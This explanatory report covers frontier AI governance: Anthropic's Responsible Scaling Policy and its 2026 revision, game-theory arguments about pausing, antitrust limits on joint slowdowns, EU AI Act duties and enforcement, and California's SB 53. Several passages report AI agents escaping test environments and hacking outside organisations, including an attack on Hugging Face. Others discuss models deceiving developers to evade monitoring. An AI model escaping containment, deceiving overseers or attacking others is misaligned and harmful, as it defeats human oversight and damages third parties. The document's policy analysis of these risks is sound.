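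A developer can't tell exactly when a model in training will cross a threshold, so Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities every time "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.) It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If that point were 60 units, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9, just before that point, would be tested again by 39.6, still well short of 60.

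If a test was triggered before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test and resume training. Otherwise, it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during the pause.

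Under the policy, Anthropic could almost never cite the conduct of others as a reason to loosen its rules. It foresaw doing so only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote ruled out treating a model as safer merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

The promise to pause was conditional for its last sixteen months. Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Yet the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate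 safeguards. Many people took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic's main rivals had similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it requires a rival's release and a public announcement, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards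 to the behavior of a less careful company.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help an expert team build a new kind of biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require security that can keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if its rivals do not.

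Anthropic has replaced the general promise to pause with two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company must explain why its models' benefits justify their risks. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge it.

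Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and its own precautions are worse. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Neither promise applies if a competitor has a comparable model and has not contained the risk, which is when pausing is hardest.

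Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy in an accompanying post. Thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the matter unclear, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

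Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Events that month suggest how this could become a problem. On 10 February, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and that its assessments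 were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so the change did not simply spare it the work.

### A game with two developers

The competition argument is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose that developers A and B must each decide whether to pause, with these made-up payoffs:

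| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A should therefore continue whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have preferred the 3 each from pausing together.

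If continuing carries a penalty of 2, continuing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and continuing together is worth −1 instead of 1. Pausing is then better whatever the other developer does, so both pause. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, but both developers must face it. If only A does, A pauses, B continues and A gets nothing. A promise by A alone leads to this outcome, because only A would be embarrassed by breaking it. A regulator can impose the penalty on both. Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

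A conditional promise might also work. If A can convince B that it will do whatever B does, B gets 3 if it pauses and 1 otherwise, so it will pause. Anthropic's clause about careful competitors has some of this logic, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. B gains little by being careful if a third developer, C, is careless and that releases Anthropic anyway.

The payoffs in the table are assumed, but real developers disagree about them, mainly because they disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce a developer's payoff by 10 points. If continuing raises the probability of a catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds 1 point and the developer should pause even if its rival doesn't. An executive who estimates the added risk at 1 percentage point will continue, while one who estimates it at 20 will pause.

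Reputation could also give a lone pause some value. Williams and Freund argue that it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and could have pushed others to act. Staff who leave can make it harder for a developer to continue. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. Customers probably create pressure both for and against a pause, since a business may value a careful supplier but still leave for a much better model.

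Developers can also pause briefly to fix a known fault, which gives rivals much less of a lead than a pause with no end date. That same month, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline.

### The critics' case and the defence

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures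 within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons. The broader complaint, that Anthropic gained trust from a promise and then dropped it as the more demanding levels came closer, is stronger. But the signatories don't agree on what should replace the promise. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, and the text contains no proposal for a particular duty.

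Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone would let less careful firms take the lead. This holds only if Anthropic is close enough to the front for its absence to matter, its rivals are less careful, and it does something useful with its position. Every leading developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses. The argument is therefore a much better reason for common rules than for trusting any one company.

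Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Its lobbying is a fair test of how seriously it takes its argument, and the evidence is unflattering. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and argues that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because its ideas on slowing development were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and responds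 that the draft was a bad sign even as an opening offer.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

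If neither developer will pause alone, they could agree to pause together. US antitrust law makes this risky, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restraints that harm competition, and a pact to slow down limits what they offer their customers. Both developers in the table gain by holding back together, as the members of a cartel do. A good motive may not protect them, since the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that without their ban on competitive bidding, price competition would lead to unsafe work.

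Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the talks but should mediate "or at least enable" them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Altman thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. Amodei and Altman can both be right, because a company needs no waiver to test its own models or to stop training them, but it may need one to make stopping depend on a rival's promise to do the same.

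Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the public exchange was part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. An agreement will be hard to prove, since courts generally require more evidence than competitors acting alike, and the companies may just have stated similar opinions. Even a weak case can discourage firms from making more specific promises to one another.

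In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies that sharing test methods or reports of dangerous faults is acceptable. Guidance probably wouldn't protect a joint pause, which restricts output directly. A law requiring every developer to meet the same conditions before continuing would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

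### Which parts of the policy changed conduct

The best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior concerns the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company switched on in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says it applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the classifiers without the policy. But the duty was specific and had to be met by the time a model was released, so a failure would have been hard to hide from staff.

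The policy was less effective at holding Anthropic to its original requirements. In October 2024 the company disclosed several lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests, and failed to design the tests in one area around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

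The February revision kept the existing ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic had already built and found practical, but removed the company's obligation to stop if it could not build the next safeguards.

Anthropic has since paused without that obligation. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence against the simple game, in which continuing is always the better choice. It's hard to tell which circumstances led to the pause, since Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion from its share sale eleven days earlier and had just faced the critics' statement. The pause is also narrower than the old promise, which covered training. The 2023 policy set conditions for resuming training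 after a pause, but under the current policy Anthropic can decide for itself when to resume, unless one of the clauses about competitors applies.

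## The EU AI Act: binding duties along the whole supply chain

The EU AI Act gives developers and deployers duties that they cannot drop by revising a policy, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It applies to companies that sell AI in the European Union, wherever they are based, and to organisations that use AI there. It became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, the last in August 2028.

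The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* recounts. Some duties therefore depend on what a model can do and others on what people use it for.

All developers of general-purpose AI must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes extra duties for the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". Their developers must address large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.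 Developers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. "High-risk" uses are legal but carry most of the remaining duties. They include hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and the safety components of products such as surgical robots. People using a chatbot must be told that it is AI, and most other software carries few or no duties.

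Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the division of duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A model developer can foresee that its model might help someone write malware, and it controls the training that could prevent this. But only the bank using the model can make sure that a person checks a loan rejection.

### One model, from its developer to a loan applicant

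Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, a software vendor uses it to build a tool that scores applicants for personal loans, and a bank buys the tool. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and the rules for it start on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

| Party | Role in the Act | Main duties | Start |
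|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document the model and tell the vendor what it can and cannot do; publish a summary of training content; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Software vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check data for bias; write technical documents and instructions; build in logging and human oversight; assess whether the tool complies; monitor it after sale | December 2027 |
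| Bank | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the tool; check the data it feeds in; monitor results and report problems; keep logs; inform applicants; assess effects on their rights | December 2027 |

Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names. The model developer may never have tested for this, since it doesn't have to know that anyone is using its model to score loans. The vendor does know, and has to look for such biases before selling the tool. Under the amended Act, the vendor may in exceptional cases use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, if other data won't work. The bank may also use such data to look for bias, but has no duty to do so.

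As the last check, the bank's staff must understand the tool well enough to question a score, and the bank must tell the vendor and the authorities about risks it finds. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* gives six months as the minimum for keeping logs, which let an investigator reconstruct what happened. Under a special rule for banks, they keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

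Only some deployers have to assess effects on fundamental rights: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before a bank first uses an AI tool to score credit, it must write down whom the tool will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the authority that supervises them.

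Three authorities could supervise this chain. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model. A national authority supervises the vendor, and the bank usually answers to its financial supervisor. If the model developer had built the scoring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, but the bank would still answer to a national authority.

### When a deployer becomes a developer

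The bank can take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens. The bank might sell or use the tool under its own name. It might modify the tool substantially, for instance by retraining it on the bank's loan records in a way the vendor's assessment did not cover. Or it might use software that was not high-risk, such as a general office chatbot, to decide on loans.

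The original vendor then stops being the legal provider of that system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the vendor must still give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. Authorities can now fine a vendor that doesn't do this.

However, a vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The exception is fair to a chatbot company that never wanted its product used for loan decisions. But it also gives every seller of general software a reason to put the same ban in its terms. A bank that ignores the ban then has to meet all of a developer's duties with little of the developer's information.

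A separate test applies to becoming the developer of a general-purpose *model*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act itself does not settle the question, and that the threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company would become the developer only by using more than 10²⁵ to modify it. A bank that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations, one thirty-thousandth of the original amount, does not become the model's developer, though it may still become the provider of a high-risk system.

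This threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove many of a model's safeguards. Teichmann calls the line between modifying a model and providing a new one a serious grey area, and suggests also considering how far the model's behavior has changed and whether it has a new high-risk use. These criteria would reflect the danger better, but a start-up could not know its legal position until it had trained and tested the model.

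### The Code of Practice

A developer of a systemic-risk model must "assess and mitigate" the risks, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way.

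Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each new model around its release, and reports serious incidents within days. It also commits to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This resembles Anthropic's old promise to pause, except that a public authority can ask for the reasoning. The company still writes the criteria for what is acceptable, so the code shares the weakness of vague safety frameworks.

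*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

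The main benefit of signing the code is easier supervision. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must give more detailed answers. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

Signing the code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. A signatory can therefore follow the code in good faith and still lose a case. That is a reasonable trade-off for letting companies help shape the rules, but it weakens the incentive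 for a company like Meta to join.

### From a question to a recall

Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes in its timeline. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act in stages:

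1. It holds a technical dialogue with the developer. The European Commission describes this as its "first tool of choice".
2. It requests documents and information. A developer that refuses, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine.
3. It evaluates the model, if the information is not enough or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
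4. It requires the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The developer can offer commitments during the last stage. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding and the case can end there. The Commission can punish a company for breaking these commitments, whereas the White House and Seoul promises had no such enforcement.

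The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office has further powers when the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can enter and search the company's premises in the EU and question staff about the product. If the company resists an order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, this would be about €2.7 million a day.

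A recall is the strongest measure, but its effect depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Switching off a widely used model would also disable every product that depends on it, including the bank's scoring tool, so the Commission has strong reasons to choose a milder measure.

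### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

The duties on the vendor and the bank were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the EU adopted the regulation that postponed them. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models, the original bans and the AI Office's powers did not change.

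The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and argued that starting on time would have raised costs without good cause. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the European Parliament describes the rest as still in development.

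Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a credit-scoring tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard, its vendor has to decide what that means and hope the authority agrees. A large vendor can pay lawyers and testers to build its own case, but a small one may have to do the work twice, before the standard appears and again afterwards.

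The argument against delay is that loan applicants must wait longer for protection because of late standards, which were not their fault. Even without a technical standard, a bank can keep logs, train staff to question scores and tell people that it uses AI, so the EU could have let those duties start on time. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply, but applicants who don't know how a tool scored them will find these laws hard to use.

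*Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry's large part in writing the standards could weaken them. It may also slow them down, because the companies on the committees have less reason to hurry if missing standards postpone the law. There is no evidence here that anybody stalled on purpose. The Commission's original proposal would have made this problem worse by tying the start date to the readiness of the standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead.

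The effective delay will often be longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. If the vendor sells the first copy of its scoring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years, and neither the vendor nor the banks that buy them will have the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems sold to private banks have no such deadline.

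This exemption is standard in product law and spares firms from recertifying old machines. It seems less suitable for software, because it gives vendors a reason to rush out a product before the deadline and then avoid improving it. Vendors update AI tools often, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly. This will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

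For now, model developers have binding duties, while the companies that build high-risk tools on their models do not. In the simplified version of Laufer and colleagues' model described earlier, a minimum for the specialist alone made the product less safe. The same minimum for the developer alone would raise safety from 2 to 2.8, because the specialist would still gain from adding its usual one unit. The order of the EU's dates is therefore better than the reverse. But the developers' duties mostly cover documentation and large-scale dangers, and do little about a biased credit score.

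Cost remains an objection even with more time to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment of effects on rights costs €20,000. That is 4 cents per application for a bank with 500,000 loan applications a year, but €20 for a lender with 1,000. The 2026 regulation offers smaller developers simpler technical documents and lets a deployer refer to its existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating it. These savings are sensible because they reduce paperwork but leave the duty in place. The regulation also weakened one duty. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support their learning.

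### What companies have done so far

There is little public evidence of how developers behave, partly because the code requires them to send most documents to the AI Office and publish only limited information. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it, and that the office has used its dialogues with them to improve their practices. The Commission gives no examples, and has an interest in the first year looking productive.

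The number of published safety frameworks did not rise after the duties began, and Mistral, which signed the code, had none on METR's list. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office, so its absence from the list does not show that it broke the code. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had already signed the code, withdrew its general promise to pause, so signing evidently did not stop it from weakening its public commitments.

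The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

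Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

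In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

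These exchanges show how a law differs in practice from a promise. When the Brennan Center asked companies about their White House commitments, Amazon could leave out the security of model weights without consequence, but a company that gives the AI Office an incomplete answer risks a fine. The exchanges don't yet show that the Act made either company safer, since both had strong reasons of their own to fix the faults.

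The Act may also not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts a developer's internal tests outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission has a reasonable case, because a duty to assess systemic risks means little if developers can ignore what a model did during testing. But if the lawyers are right, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally with few duties under the Act until release.

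There is less evidence about deployers. A consultant who helps them prepare for the Act wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many read its list of developers' duties and conclude that compliance is "the vendor's job". Consultants benefit from finding such gaps, but the mistake is easy to make when the vendor knows the most about the product.

### Blurred roles and unchecked declarations

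The bank example has one developer, one vendor and one deployer, with clear handovers between them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that AI agents don't fit this pattern well. The Act is designed for systems whose limits and risks are fairly stable once in use, but an agent can choose its own steps and use new tools. A bank might at first let a general office agent gather documents, later let it summarise applicants' finances, and eventually let it recommend whom to refuse. At some point the use becomes high-risk, although nobody has bought or built a credit-scoring system.

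Under the Act, the bank becomes the provider when it changes the agent's purpose. This is right in principle, because only the bank knows what it has asked the agent to do, but the bank may not notice the change, and the agent's seller may have excluded such uses and so owe the bank no help. The new rules on sharing information help more when a vendor knowingly builds a high-risk product. The vendor and its suppliers must then agree in writing what information and technical access each supplier will provide. This applies even to developers who release a general-purpose model for free. A small vendor can therefore point to the law when a large developer offers it take-it-or-leave-it terms.

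Developers' own declarations are a bigger problem. In the bank's chain, the vendor assesses its own tool, because biometric systems are the only stand-alone high-risk systems that can currently need an outside assessor. The model developer also runs its own safety tests and reports the results. In a November 2026 letter, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

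Defenders of the Act can reply that a false declaration now carries a penalty and that the AI Office has other sources of information. Employees can report violations confidentially, companies that build on a model can report its developer, and the office can test a model itself. These are advantages over the voluntary commitments, but they work only if the office has enough skilled staff to follow up.

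The AI Office probably doesn't have enough staff yet. Before its powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy nonprofit that also backed the letter, to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's amendment calls for "adequate resources" without giving a number.

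Staffing matters as much as the size of the fine, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by skipping tests and reporting that it had run them. If it expected the maximum fine of €600 million, a chance of detection above one in twelve would deter it. If it expected a fine of €60 million, the chance would have to exceed five in six. Early fines may well be slow and small. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several large online platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, another EU law, began to apply to them, but fined none of them in the first year.

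## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws: publish your rules and follow them

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set fairly detailed requirements for developers of frontier models. They would have had to write a full safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Under SB 53, developers must write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them.

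| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Full protocol before training starts | Published framework; the developer decides how strict it is |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Ban on releasing some models | No ban, unless the developer's own framework contains one |
| Audits | Outside audits | None |
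| Harm | New liability | Fines for breaking the Act, but no new liability for harm |
| Cloud companies | Must check who their customers are | No requirement |
| Public bodies | Dedicated regulatory board | An emergency agency receives reports and the attorney general enforces |

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe several of these differences in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The two also report that an early draft of SB 53 still required audits for some systems, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that what remains is only "disclosure of intentions".

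The explanation is partly political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. There is also a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The Assembly committee quotes a warning that early safety measures may prove useless if the evidence behind them is thin, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A disclosure law produces at least some of the missing evidence.

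### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool would not qualify, even if it rejected many applicants.

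A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune the model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the Act applies. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

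A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The Act doesn't fix the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The company can therefore lawfully weaken its own rules as long as it publishes its reasons.

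Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, this covers little more than intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken to follow the framework. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

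SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about models used only inside a company. The framework must cover the risks of such use, including that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must send a summary of its assessments of these risks to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. The public can't see these summaries, but they matter because developers often run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

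Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

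A July 2026 incident shows how much this can leave out. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed under unfair-competition and nuisance law. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, a developer would have to report the attack only under the deception clause, and could dispute whether that clause applied. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned that the high reporting threshold might leave governments with too little information to deal with later harms.

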